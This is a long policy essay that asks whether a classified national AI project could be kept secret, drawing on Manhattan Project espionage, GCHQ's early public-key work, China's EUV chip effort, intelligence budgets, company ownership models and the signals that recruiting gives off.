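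Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that by the summer of 1945 the Army's work on an atomic weapon was an "open secret" among Washington politicians and journalists. So the project kept its purpose from most of the public, but people near the sites or close to the government knew much more than the "best-kept secret" story suggests.

The Germans knew very little about the Manhattan Project. Their spies in America were mostly caught early, and none got inside the project, according to OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995). Their physicists heard rumours of a British or American bomb but nothing firmer. After Germany's defeat, the British held ten leading German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and secretly recorded their conversations. When the news from Hiroshima arrived, some suspected it was propaganda. One contributor to the discussion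 on Restricted Data argues that the only secret that really mattered in the war was one the Germans never learned, that the Americans were confident enough to spend billions.

It is hard to say how much the security system helped keep the Manhattan Project secret from the Axis powers. Wellerstein thinks they stayed ignorant largely because they had hardly any working intelligence service inside the United States, and they missed several prominent leaks. Germany had also never committed to a full bomb programme, so it had less reason to look for one elsewhere.

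There is even less evidence about Japan. Rumours reached Tokyo, but no Japanese spy is known to have infiltrated the project. Japan did once interrupt work at Hanford, but only by chance. On 10 March 1945, one of the many bomb-carrying balloons it had released to drift across the Pacific hit a power line, briefly shutting down the reactors that made plutonium.

The Soviet Union knew about the bomb almost from the beginning. Its intelligence service first heard of British and American discussions in September 1941, nearly a year before the Army set up its Manhattan District. The source was probably John Cairncross, private secretary to a British official who saw some of the discussions, though Cairncross denied it in 1993. Donald Maclean, another Briton spying for the Soviets, sent a similar report at about the same time. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist working on the bomb in Britain, offered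 them his services late that year.

More specific reports followed. In the summer of 1943, a source known only as QUANTUM described gaseous diffusion, one way of separating out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. In the summer of 1944, a stranger walked into the Soviet consulate in New York, left a package of secret documents about the project and disappeared. Theodore Hall, a nineteen-year-old physicist at Los Alamos, approached the Soviets in October 1944 according to the Nuclear Museum, or in November according to OSTI. He gave them the basic science of the implosion bomb, which squeezes plutonium until it explodes. Fuchs, who had moved to Los Alamos, passed on information about the bomb in June 1945, and the laboratory's own account, *Spies*, confirms that he handed over sketches of the plutonium bomb.

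The security officers broke up one spy ring at Berkeley in 1943 and another at the Chicago laboratory in 1944. But they learned of the spying at Los Alamos only after the war, and by then Fuchs, Hall and an Army machinist called David Greenglass had all spied there without knowing about one another. Aftergood (2014), in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a page from the project's 1944 internal history, which states that prompt action had kept any substantial amount of information from getting out. People who run a secret project can't easily tell whether they have kept the secret, because they know only about the spies they catch.

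At Potsdam in July 1945, Truman told Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He showed little interest, and Truman did not realise how much Stalin already knew.

The value of the stolen information is less clear. OSTI estimates that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least twelve to eighteen months, and the bomb the Soviets tested in August 1949 was almost identical to the American plutonium design. But a contributor to the Restricted Data discussion guesses that the Soviets would have had some kind of bomb around the same time anyway, because their real difficulty was a shortage of good uranium ore. If so, protecting the method better would have gained the Americans little.

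### Hiroshima and the official account

The attack on Hiroshima revealed to everyone that an atomic bomb was feasible. A capable rival can work out a lot from that one fact. Once the German scientists at Farm Hall believed the news, they found the mistakes in their calculations within days and saw how a uranium bomb could work. They still couldn't have built one, because making the enriched uranium had accounted for well over half the cost of the American project.

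Stalin had received spies' reports about the bomb for several years, but Hiroshima seems to have persuaded him to spend far more on building one. His government had run a small atomic programme for more than two years on the strength of those reports. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, his security chief, to build the bomb with almost unlimited resources.

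An AI project might lose its lead sooner after such a revelation than the Manhattan Project did. The Soviets had to build mines, reactors and separation plants before they could use what they knew. A rival that already owns large data centres could start testing ideas the same week, though it might still lack enough chips or the right method.

The American government then published much of the science itself. On 11 August 1945 it gave the press the Smyth Report, an account of the project by the Princeton physicist Henry Smyth, for use on radio that evening and in newspapers the next day. Groves had asked Smyth for the report in April 1944, more than a year before anyone had a working bomb.

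Groves wanted to control what came out. Thousands of scientists were about to go home, and the report would show them what they could safely discuss. He also wanted it to name the people who deserved credit, because he thought this would make them less tempted to talk. Smyth could include a fact if it helped readers understand the project or was of real scientific interest. The fact also had to meet one of several tests of harmlessness, such as that competent scientists already knew it, or that a group of fifteen in a well-equipped college laboratory could discover it within a year. The report therefore explained a good deal of nuclear physics and described the sites, but left out how the bombs were put together, the metallurgy of plutonium and much of the chemistry.

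James Chadwick, the head of the British scientists in the project, could not at first understand why the Americans would publish an account of it. Groves and James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, persuaded him that a limited account might help protect the most important facts. It may have done so, but the first thousand copies contained a sentence hinting that waste products could poison a reactor and stop it working. Groves had the sentence removed from the edition that Princeton University Press published soon afterwards, so anyone who compared the two editions could see what had worried him.

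Many American scientists thought secrecy was futile. They argued that there was "no secret to be kept", because Soviet physicists could discover the same facts about nature, according to Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*. They thought secrecy would at best slow a rival slightly, and would do American science considerable harm. They were right that the Soviets could do the physics. But the United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and a secret can still be worth having even if it lasts only that long.

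### A secret that other people found

GCHQ, the British codebreaking agency, later kept a secret that required no factories, closed towns or hidden funding. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which somebody had to deliver safely. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ showed that this was unnecessary in principle. The recipient could publish one key, which anyone could use to lock a message, and keep a second key secret for unlocking it. This is now called public-key cryptography.

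Ellis did not know how to make such a pair of keys. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined the agency, worked out a way in 1973. His method works because a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers but has great difficulty recovering them from the result. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found another method, which lets two people agree on a secret key even if an enemy is listening to the line.

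GCHQ told the public nothing, but in 1976 two Americans, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the general idea and essentially the same method Williamson had found. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found essentially the same method as Cocks. They did not know about GCHQ's earlier work. The agency acknowledged it only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

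GCHQ kept this secret better than the Manhattan Project kept its own. The few mathematicians who knew it did not tell the public for 27 years. But GCHQ and any allies it told had the idea to themselves for only about six years, and the practical methods for three or four. After that, the only secret left was that GCHQ had been first. It could forbid its own staff to talk, but it could not stop mathematicians in California and Massachusetts from working on the same problem.

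Britain had a similar experience with Colossus, the electronic computer its wartime codebreakers built. A contributor to Restricted Data notes that the Americans publicised their own early computer, ENIAC, while the British did not even hint at theirs for decades. This secrecy protected Britain's knowledge of codebreaking but did not stop other countries from developing computers.

These examples may make secrecy look weaker than it is. An agency has little reason to reveal a discovery that nobody else has made, so the cases known to outsiders are mostly ones where the secret had already lost its value. Still, these examples are a bad sign for a classified AI project whose advantage is a training method. Far more people are looking for better ways to train AI models today than were looking for new kinds of code in 1973, and many of them have the computers to test their ideas.

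### What has changed since 1945

Wellerstein points out that nobody publicly called for the first Manhattan Project, whereas people now constantly demand a new one for cancer, solar power or cybersecurity. A few well-connected scientists lobbied Roosevelt in private, and security officers would have visited anyone who campaigned openly for an atomic bomb. By contrast, an official report to Congress raised the idea of a national AI project in 2024. Foreign intelligence services therefore know that the US might try it, and will already be watching for signs that it has begun.

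The war made people willing to accept secrecy and gave the Army ways to punish those who did not. Legislators approved money without knowing its purpose because their leaders told them it would help win the war. Newspapers dropped stories when a censor called. The Army drafted some of the suspected spies at Berkeley and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them. Without a war on that scale, an American government would have no national press code and no draft to use against suspected spies. It could still prosecute employees who leaked, but it would have much less power over a newspaper that had received the leak.

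Hidden budgets have survived better than censorship. Edmondson notes that some CIA activities never appear in the published spending bills. People in Congress told her that a secret like the bomb could not be kept today because somebody would leak it for attention. She is less sure because, in her experience, senior members of the national security committees tend to keep secrets. Statecraft puts the $800 million of 1944 at roughly $12 billion in today's money. A few legislators might manage to hide that much again, but they could hardly hide $122 billion a year, today's equivalent of the Manhattan Project's peak share of economic output.

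Nobody could photograph Hanford from orbit in 1944. German aircraft couldn't reach it, and the Japanese balloon that did reach it carried no camera. Commercial satellites would now show a site that size. Wartime censors let local papers report the land purchases but kept the story out of the national press. That would achieve nothing now that anyone can read local papers online.

There was also no nuclear industry when the bomb project began. Fission had been in the newspapers since 1939, but no company sold reactors, and so few people understood the subject that Bush could imagine controlling them all. Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data* quotes him writing, before the project began, that if a bomb came to look practical, it might be well to bring "practically every physicist in the country" with the right knowledge under government control. Even then, the Soviet physicist Georgy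 Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had stopped appearing and guessed what was going on. AI companies have hundreds of millions of users and publish new results every month. A state that took over the leading companies would have to explain why their services and publications had stopped.

The weakness of the enemy's spies may have helped most to keep these projects secret. Wellerstein calls the Manhattan Project lucky, because the clues were available and the Soviets did piece them together. The Soviets succeeded with volunteers who believed in the Soviet cause, at a time when neither the Americans nor the British had a single agent in Moscow. If Harris and Harris are right about how thoroughly Chinese intelligence has already penetrated the AI companies, a new project would face an opponent much more like the Soviet Union than like Germany.

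## Whether public money brings commercial pressure back

A classified project funded by Congress would have no shareholders of its own, but whether it could ignore commercial pressure depends mostly on its size. A project costing a few billion dollars a year could run on secret funds and answer to a handful of legislators. A project intended to overtake private AI companies would need more money than the intelligence budgets contain. It would also depend on chips, data centres and researchers from businesses with shareholders and customers.

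### What would fit in a secret budget

Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project's peak share of output, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion a year in the American economy of mid-2025, which was about $30.5 trillion. The natural place to hide such a sum is the intelligence budget, which has two parts. The National Intelligence Program pays for agencies such as the CIA, and Congress gave it $78.1 billion for fiscal 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *ODNI Discloses $78.1B in FY2026 Intelligence Appropriations*. The Military Intelligence Program supports military operations and received $30.9 billion, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW Discloses $31B FY26 Military Intelligence Program Budget*. By comparison, Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, though not all of it in AI.

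| Spending | Billions of dollars | Share of the two intelligence budgets |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, bought once | 5.6 | 5% |
| Both intelligence budgets, fiscal 2026 | 109 | 100% |
| One year at the Manhattan Project's peak share of output | 122 | 112% |
| One year at the Apollo programme's peak share | 244 | 224% |
| The four companies' planned investment in 2026 | 725 | 665% |

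A modern Manhattan Project would cost more than the two intelligence budgets combined, so Congress would have to more than double their published totals to fit it in. The project would also be conspicuous in the Pentagon's much larger budget. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* puts the funding in the Senate's fiscal 2026 defence bill at $852.5 billion, and the project would take one-seventh of that.

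Even $122 billion is only about a sixth of what the four companies planned to invest. A state that wanted the largest cluster would have to take over some of the companies' machines or let private investors pay for new ones, as Harris and Harris suggest. Those investors would want to know what they were buying.

A smaller project would be much easier to hide in the intelligence budget. The performance per dollar that Berg and Ho assume implies that an H100 costs about $45,000, so 100,000 of them would cost $4.5 billion. They also assume that hardware makes up 80% of the total cost, which would then be $5.6 billion. Congress cut the National Intelligence Program by $3.2 billion in fiscal 2025 and raised it by $4.8 billion in fiscal 2026, and outsiders can only guess which activities shrank or grew. A purchase spread over two years could go unnoticed among changes of that size. A cluster this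 large is also about the biggest that a state might hide from satellites, so budgets and satellite images seem to limit a secret project to roughly the same size.

The Pentagon asked for $50 billion for the military programme for fiscal 2027, 62% more than it received for 2026. If approved, the increase would be enough to pay for three secret AI clusters, though nothing in the published figures suggests that any of the money is for one.

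### How the spending stays secret

Congress usually hides a programme by describing it vaguely in the public bill and putting the details in a classified annex, which members can read only in a secure room. The public can often see how much money is involved. Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF* describes a bill from Senate Republicans that would add $3.7 billion to a space launch programme in fiscal 2027. More than half of the increase, $2.1 billion, is for a "classified adjustment". A foreign analyst who reads the bill learns little more than that these senators want to add $2.1 billion for something secret, probably to do with space.

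For its most sensitive work, the Pentagon can set up a special access programme, which admits only people on an approved list, whatever clearance they already hold. The Pentagon normally reports on these programmes to the defence committees of Congress every year. For a few programmes, the defence secretary can waive much of that reporting and inform only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee. There are four committees, so this means informing about eight legislators, close to the seven whom officials briefed on the atomic bomb in 1944.

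Budget totals are harder to hide. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the law has since 2007 required the director to publish how much Congress appropriated for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days of the end of the fiscal year. In *DNI Releases FY 2027 Budget Request Figure for the National Intelligence Program* (2026), ODNI gave the total requested for fiscal year 2027, $81.9 billion, and said that the classified details would stay secret.

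No statute requires the Pentagon to publish its total military intelligence budget, although it has released figures going back to 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The Pentagon could fund an AI project from that budget and stop publishing the total. But after nearly twenty years of figures, foreign intelligence services would notice the change and would probably look harder.

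Officials also have less freedom to borrow from other programmes than Roosevelt had in 1942. According to *Senate Report 119-51*, on the intelligence bill for fiscal 2026, agencies may move national intelligence money to a different purpose only as the National Security Act allows. A project that suddenly needed another $2 billion for chips might have to go back to Congress.

### Asking again every year

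Secret programmes do not always get the funding they request. In fiscal 2026 Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $3.8 billion less than requested and the military intelligence programme $2.7 billion less. Together those cuts exceed the price of the 100,000-chip cluster. The director of a classified AI project would therefore have to show results to somebody, much as a company's chief executive does.

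The director could do most of this in private. Before the Senate's appropriators voted on defence spending for fiscal 2026, their defence subcommittee took testimony from Pentagon and intelligence officials at six hearings in five weeks. If the project wanted another $3 billion, its director could use a closed session to show senators the model breaking into a copy of a foreign air defence network, without any foreign government seeing the demonstration. The senators could then put the money in the annex, and their colleagues could approve it on trust.

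This gets harder as the sums grow, because other programmes lose money and their supporters ask why. In its 2027 budget, the administration requested $4.0 billion for the National Science Foundation, which had received about $8.8 billion the year before. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes a former White House official criticising that cut of less than $5 billion. To find $122 billion, the leaders of Congress would have to cut programmes that almost every member cares about, raise taxes or borrow. Asking for trust would be a weak answer to hundreds of legislators who had not seen the demonstration.

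Legislators may also doubt a demonstration held in a closed room. In its 1984 missile defence test, the Pentagon made the target easier to find and didn't tell Congress, so a careful committee would want its own experts to choose the AI model's tasks. The House intelligence committee's bill for fiscal 2027 already combines more investment in AI with stronger oversight, according to ExecutiveGov. Each expert a committee brings in makes the demonstration more believable but is also another person who has to keep the secret.

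Congress also learns about secret work from contractors, and the White House has been trying to control that. Defense Daily reports that President Trump told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks them for information and to work with it on the answers. This could keep a project's failures from its critics for a while. But Patterson found in 1945 that legislators became restless when they could learn nothing officially, and such legislators can vote against a project's funding.

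### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, a science programme that the government compares with the Manhattan Project, is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project. Its director and partners publicise it constantly.

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. The order told the energy secretary to combine the national laboratories' scientists, supercomputers and data into one research system, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025). The aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade, according to the Department of Energy (2026).

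The order named no budget, Converge Digest noted at the time, so the money came in stages. GovCon Wire lists $320 million in December, $293 million in March and a $1 billion partnership with Japan in June. In July the administration announced more than $5 billion from over 15 federal agencies, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The Pentagon alone expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission*.

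On 8 October the White House announced that eleven companies would also provide $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. Most of this comes from chipmakers, although Townhall's column on curing cancer attributes it to "leading developers". MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia and $500 million from AMD. OpenAI pledged $200 million, and Anthropic and Google pledged $150 million each. The other six companies pledged a total of $400 million.

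According to The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms*, none of the $2.4 billion is cash, and the announcement does not explain how the companies valued their credits or when they will deliver them. A company that values its credits at list price may be giving up much less than it claims. Even if the credits were worth their stated value and the government spent its $5 billion in a single year, the total would be about 6% of a modern Manhattan Project.

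The officials in charge clearly feel they have to keep making the case for money. In April Darío Gil, the mission's director, told an audience at a Washington think tank that Congress had given "fantastic support" but that keeping ahead of China would take more. He acknowledged that Congress controls the money, and he has spoken often about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers. Discussing the shortage publicly also reveals it to China. In July the administration announced the $5 billion less than an hour before Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, appeared before a House committee, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Agencies Commit More Than $5B for Genesis Mission*. The timing may have been a coincidence, since a summit on the mission took place the same day, but it may still have helped the case for funding.

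A Townhall columnist wants the president to direct the mission towards curing cancer before his term ends. Commercial investors similarly demand spectacular results by a fixed date. A classified project would face less pressure from columnists, but a president who knew about it might still want such a result before leaving office.

Genesis is open by design, so we can learn little from its publicity about how a secret project would behave. But it also has a secret part. *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, handles classified AI development for the mission. One of the challenges announced in July is to use AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. The existence of this work is public, but the results need not be published. Classified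 AI work can therefore use a public programme's money and computers while its managers keep the capabilities secret, provided they accept that people will know roughly what they are working on.

### What the companies would still have to say

Companies are involved in Genesis at every level. In the first round of 278 awards, more companies took part than universities, national laboratories or non-profit organisations. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI among the organisations that signed early agreements.

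Several companies publicised their Genesis Mission agreements at once. PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* quotes blog posts from Amazon, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Nvidia. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI also says publicly that its reasoning models run on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. In an interview for *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* (Host, 2026), Nilanjan Sengupta, an executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks, said companies invest in the mission first, "and then the revenue will flow". He thought the arrangement was less about money than about building something together. Either way, a company benefits more from government work if other customers hear about it.

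A classified contract would forbid such blog posts. How much else the company would have to reveal depends on the arrangement.

If the state buys the whole company, it removes the shareholders for good, but the purchase itself could reveal a lot. Owners who have to sell will want a high price, and their best argument for one may be a model that nobody outside has seen. If they thought the government had paid too little, they could go to court, where a judge would have to hear evidence about what that model can do. The court could seal the evidence, but a surprisingly high settlement would still be a clue to the model's capabilities. The state would then have to decide whether to keep the company's chatbot running. Millions of users would notice if it were switched off, but keeping it would leave the state with a business that needed to attract customers.

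Under an exclusive contract, the company keeps its shareholders but works only for the government, so it no longer has to impress the public. American securities rules keep classified information out of company filings, but a listed company still has to report its revenue. If the government paid the company $5 billion in the first year and $15 billion in the third, a foreign intelligence service could read the accounts and conclude that the company's work was probably succeeding. The government could prevent this by fixing the payments years in advance, but it would risk overpaying if the work failed.

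The company's employees would probably still own shares. They would gain if investors learned how good the model was, and nothing in the contract could remove that incentive.

The third arrangement is a classified branch inside a company that still sells to the public. The rest of the company still faces all the ordinary commercial pressures, but its spending also does much to hide the branch. The four companies that invest the most planned to spend an average of about $180 billion each in 2026, so one of them could buy $4.5 billion of chips for a classified cluster and raise its total by only 2.5%, which no shareholder would question. A specialised AI laboratory would find it harder, because its investors watch every large purchase of chips and expect a product to follow.

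The branch would have more trouble keeping its knowledge from the public business. Suppose its researchers discover a way to halve the cost of training. Their colleagues in the public business are about to spend billions on the company's next model, and the chief executive, who has a clearance, knows about the discovery. If the company uses it, competitors will see prices fall and look for the reason. If the company doesn't, its shareholders will pay for the secret without knowing it. The government could compensate the company, but the company would have to record the payment in its accounts somehow.

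Rivals could also use the public models to estimate what the branch has. If the public and classified models come from the same large training run, a foreign government can buy access to the public one, test it, and assume that the classified one is at least as good. The branch can then hide only the capabilities it has added.

### Keeping the investors on purpose

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes that one or more companies develop AGI and sell shares as widely as possible around the world. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies and could block dangerous products. The government would also promise not to nationalise the companies, which might spread their data centres across several countries to make that promise harder to break.

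In Bostrom's fullest example, a single "AGI Corp" sells classes of shares that carry different numbers of votes. Rival governments could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. He hopes that a government with a stake in the profits and some say in the company would be less resentful and less inclined to race.

He thinks a national project would be less representative than people assume. Americans are 4.2% of the world's population, so even a perfectly democratic American project would leave out the other 95.8%. He compares a nationalised project with worldwide share ownership using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one person has everything. The nationalised project scores about 0.96 if every American has an equal stake and nobody else has any. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership, though this is an informed guess.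 Both are extremely unequal, but the comparison shows that public ownership by one country is not automatically fairer to everyone else. He also doubts that a national project would stay under democratic control.

A nationalised project would be much easier to keep secret than Bostrom's company because it has to satisfy only one government. The company would have to persuade private buyers and sovereign wealth funds in dozens of countries that its shares were worth buying, and then keep reporting to them. If China owned 20%, for example, it would want to know what its stake was worth.

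The company could still protect its methods and weights, because shareholders have no right to a copy of the product. Bostrom would let the government vet technical staff and require measures against espionage. In the version with a single company, the government might also hold back competitors and make it cheaper for the company to raise money. Such a company could keep its best model private for longer than today's laboratories can, because it would be under less commercial pressure, even with far more shareholders.

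Bostrom's proposal also addresses the motive for secrecy, since a government has less reason to hide its capabilities from a rival that will share in the profits. This depends on the rival believing that the United States would honour the shares in a crisis, and Beijing might not believe it. Bostrom suggests treaties, repeated public pledges and foreign data centres partly to make that commitment more credible, but the host government would still control the police and the army where the company has its headquarters.

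### Buying the model and hiding the use

A government may not need to own the companies or hide them. Armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but governments have mostly bought these from private industry and kept secret only the last few steps of making a weapon. An enemy can learn all about generating electricity and still be unable to build a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons were unusual because the state controlled so much of their production, from processing uranium to assembling the bomb.

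If AI is more like electricity, the state can buy the same models as everyone else and add secret data, tools and training. This costs little. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, the 1,000 H100s that could retrain an existing model into a classified hacking model within days would cost about $56 million, or roughly 0.05% of the two intelligence budgets combined. Legislators would not have to give up anything to fund it, and the company that built the original model could keep advertising that model.

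The comparison with electricity works only if the secret additions provide most of the capability. Electricity does nothing by itself, whereas a sufficiently capable model might plan and carry out an attack with very little help. In that case, a rival that bought or stole the ordinary version would have most of the weapon. The state would then have a strong reason to control the model itself, and would again have to pay for the whole company or cluster.

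Even if the additions matter a lot, the government could not hide the general capability behind them. Once a company sells a model that finds software flaws, foreign governments can assume that the Pentagon has a better one. They would not know how much better it is, or which flaws it has already found.

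## What recruiting would give away

In April 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a 29-year-old Soviet physicist in the air force, wrote to Stalin urging him to restart nuclear research. According to The New York Review of Books, he had noticed that American journals were publishing no new papers on nuclear physics, and he concluded, rightly, that the Americans had a secret project. According to the Linda Hall Library, he also found nothing on fission from Britain or Germany, and suspected all three countries of working on a bomb.

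Flyorov could conclude this because fission was a small and busy field, and he knew who ought to have been publishing. Two years earlier he and a colleague had discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split by themselves, which should have interested any nuclear physicist, yet no American responded. But he was only partly right about Germany, which had a uranium project of perhaps 1,000 people but had essentially decided not to build a bomb. He could tell from the silence that some work was secret, but not how far that work had got.

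Flyorov's letter may not have changed much. It is unclear whether Stalin saw it, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*. Stalin did order a small uranium project on 28 September 1942, but the historian David Holloway, in the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, connects the order with intelligence about German work. Since October 1941, Moscow had also had a British report that a bomb was feasible. Nobody acted on it at first, partly because Stalin's security chief, Beria, suspected a trap. The Wilson Center Digital Archive credits both spies and Soviet scientists with prodding Stalin, so Flyorov was probably one influence among several.

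The Western physicists had good reason to stop publishing. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published a method for calculating how much uranium a chain reaction needs. Two Soviet physicists used it to work out that a bomb would take about 10 kilograms. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper. More papers like his would have helped rivals with the method, but their disappearance let Flyorov guess that the project existed. The director of a classified AI project would face the same choice about what researchers could publish.

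### Missing papers and missing people

Intelligence services soon made a profession of what Flyorov had done on his own. In *The Principal Uncertainty*, a history of American atomic intelligence, Houghton (2013) writes that the bomb led these services, for the first time, to treat the abilities of a country's scientists and the state of its laboratories as a key concern.

Missing papers are much weaker evidence today, because AI companies already keep a lot of their best work to themselves. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain scientist has joined a secret project, and that anyone who joins one stops publishing. If only 5% of other scientists in the field would publish nothing for two years, two years without a paper raises the analyst's estimate to about 17%. If 60% of them would publish nothing because their employers don't allow it,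 the estimate stays below 2%.

Job changes are easier to notice than they were in 1942. A well-known researcher has a professional profile, a few thousand followers and former colleagues who want to know where she went. Harris and Harris call Silicon Valley's gossip "surprisingly reliable" for anyone who knows the right people. They heard about companies' confidential training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers. A foreign intelligence officer with a plausible job at a start-up could presumably hear the same things.

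Explaining why a group left together is even harder. Suppose each member of a forty-person team has a 2% chance of leaving in any three-month period. If they decide independently, the chance that ten or more leave in the same period is about one in 200 million. But friends often leave together, usually to found a company, so an analyst would suspect a start-up before a secret project. A government could exploit this by registering a start-up with a dull name and letting the ten researchers announce that they had joined it. This cover story would become less believable after a year or two if the company had no product and never tried to raise money.

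Some people think a gathering of the top AI researchers could not be hidden. An AI researcher who disappears into government service is almost certainly working on AI. The United States gathered many of its best physicists in the 1940s without telling the public why, but a physicist who disappeared in 1943 could have been working on radar, explosives or submarine detection, so people could know that he was doing secret war work without learning anything about a bomb.

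If three AI researchers left for government jobs, there would be several possible explanations. The government already does classified AI work on nuclear weapons parts, and it could plausibly need researchers to analyse satellite images or defend its networks. If thirty left, and most of them were known for training the largest models, those explanations would look much less likely. A project might avoid attention for a long time if it recruited slowly and hired a few unknown people for each famous one, but a government that thought it was in a race would not want to recruit slowly.

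### The engineers in Shenzhen

China recently tried to hide a project of this kind. Making the most advanced chips requires machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it has never sold one to a customer in China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed that a team of former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip.

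The project's managers took great care to hide the staff. One veteran engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name. At work, he recognised other former ASML colleagues who also had aliases, and his managers told him to use their false names there. Nobody outside was supposed to know what the engineers were building or even that they were there. At Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates much of the wider effort, staff on the semiconductor teams often sleep at work and can't go home during the week. The company keeps the teams apart, so they don't know what the other teams do.

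People still revealed the project. Two people who knew about it described the prototype to Reuters, and others added details about Huawei and the recruiting. Two ASML employees in the Netherlands said Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Some of the evidence was public. Government documents offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses of roughly $420,000 to $700,000, and one of the institutes involved advertised "uncapped" salaries for researchers with doctorates in this kind of printing. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology, moved to a Shanghai institute where his team filed eight patents on extreme ultraviolet light sources in 18 months.

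With hindsight, anyone who had followed Lin's career could have guessed what China was attempting, but not the most important fact, that a prototype was running. In April 2025, after the engineers had finished it, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about a machine that can make chips in quantity. But his company knew these engineers better than anyone, and he gave no sign of knowing what they had built. European privacy laws limit how far ASML can track its former staff, and many of the recruits had recently retired, so their departures would not have looked odd. Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) mentions a China watcher who thought the Dutch authorities had failed badly.

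Reuters' sources are anonymous, and the Chinese authorities did not comment. The sources may have talked without permission, or someone in Beijing may have been happy for US officials to hear that their export controls were failing. If the account is accurate, the state hid a working prototype for most of a year, even though its interest in the technology was obvious and it had hired people whose old employer knew what they could do.

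### Offers, clearances and passports

A recruiter has to tell every candidate something, and those who say no stay in their old jobs with nothing to gain by keeping quiet. The ASML employees who talked about Huawei's recruiting, for example, had stayed at ASML. If half the candidates accept, a project that hires 300 researchers leaves another 300 people outside who know that it was hiring. The recruiter can be vague until a candidate signs a secrecy agreement, but a promise of interesting government work, with no details, is a weak pitch to someone with several other offers.

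Higher pay would help, and the project could afford it. Signing bonuses at the Chinese rates for 300 people would cost between $126 million and $210 million, less than 4% of the price of a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Leading American researchers would probably expect far more, and a government that paid them directly would have to explain salaries well above the normal civil service scale. It could let a contractor pay them instead, as it does for much other secret work. But people would still talk about offers high enough to tempt researchers away from companies that also pay in shares.

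Some researchers would refuse the job at any likely salary if it meant moving to a closed town. Dean Ball, then at George Mason University, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* that top engineers who are told to live in rural North Dakota will go to a start-up instead. Sella Nevo, the lead author of the RAND report on security levels, replies that the strictest level would isolate only the small groups who work directly on the most advanced models, because most staff don't need to read the full weights. Nevo's version would be much easier to recruit for, and fewer people would have to drop out of public view. But it would protect weights better than ideas, because a researcher who never touches the weights may still know which training method worked, and she would still live among people outside the project.

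Security clearances can also reveal recruiting. An ordinary government background check can take months or even years, and investigators may interview the applicant's friends, relatives and acquaintances. If investigators visit the friends of twenty leading AI researchers in one spring, many people will learn that the government wants those researchers for something. The government could clear people faster by accepting more risk, as Groves did with Oppenheimer.

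Many of the best candidates would have trouble getting a clearance. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at such laboratories were born abroad, and that a fairly high proportion were Chinese nationals. This is one person's estimate. AI Frontiers cites a different measure from the think tank MacroPolo, which found that nearly half of top-tier AI researchers originally come from China, judging by where they took their first degree.

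If the project turned away researchers born abroad, its recruits would be easier to spot. Suppose 1,000 researchers in America could do the work and 550 of them were born abroad. A project that needed 300 people would have to take two-thirds of the remaining 450. A foreign analyst would then have fewer people to watch, and most of them would disappear from public view. The real pool would be larger, because foreign-born researchers who have become American citizens can get clearances. Even so, the researchers who were left out would notice which of their friends had been approached.

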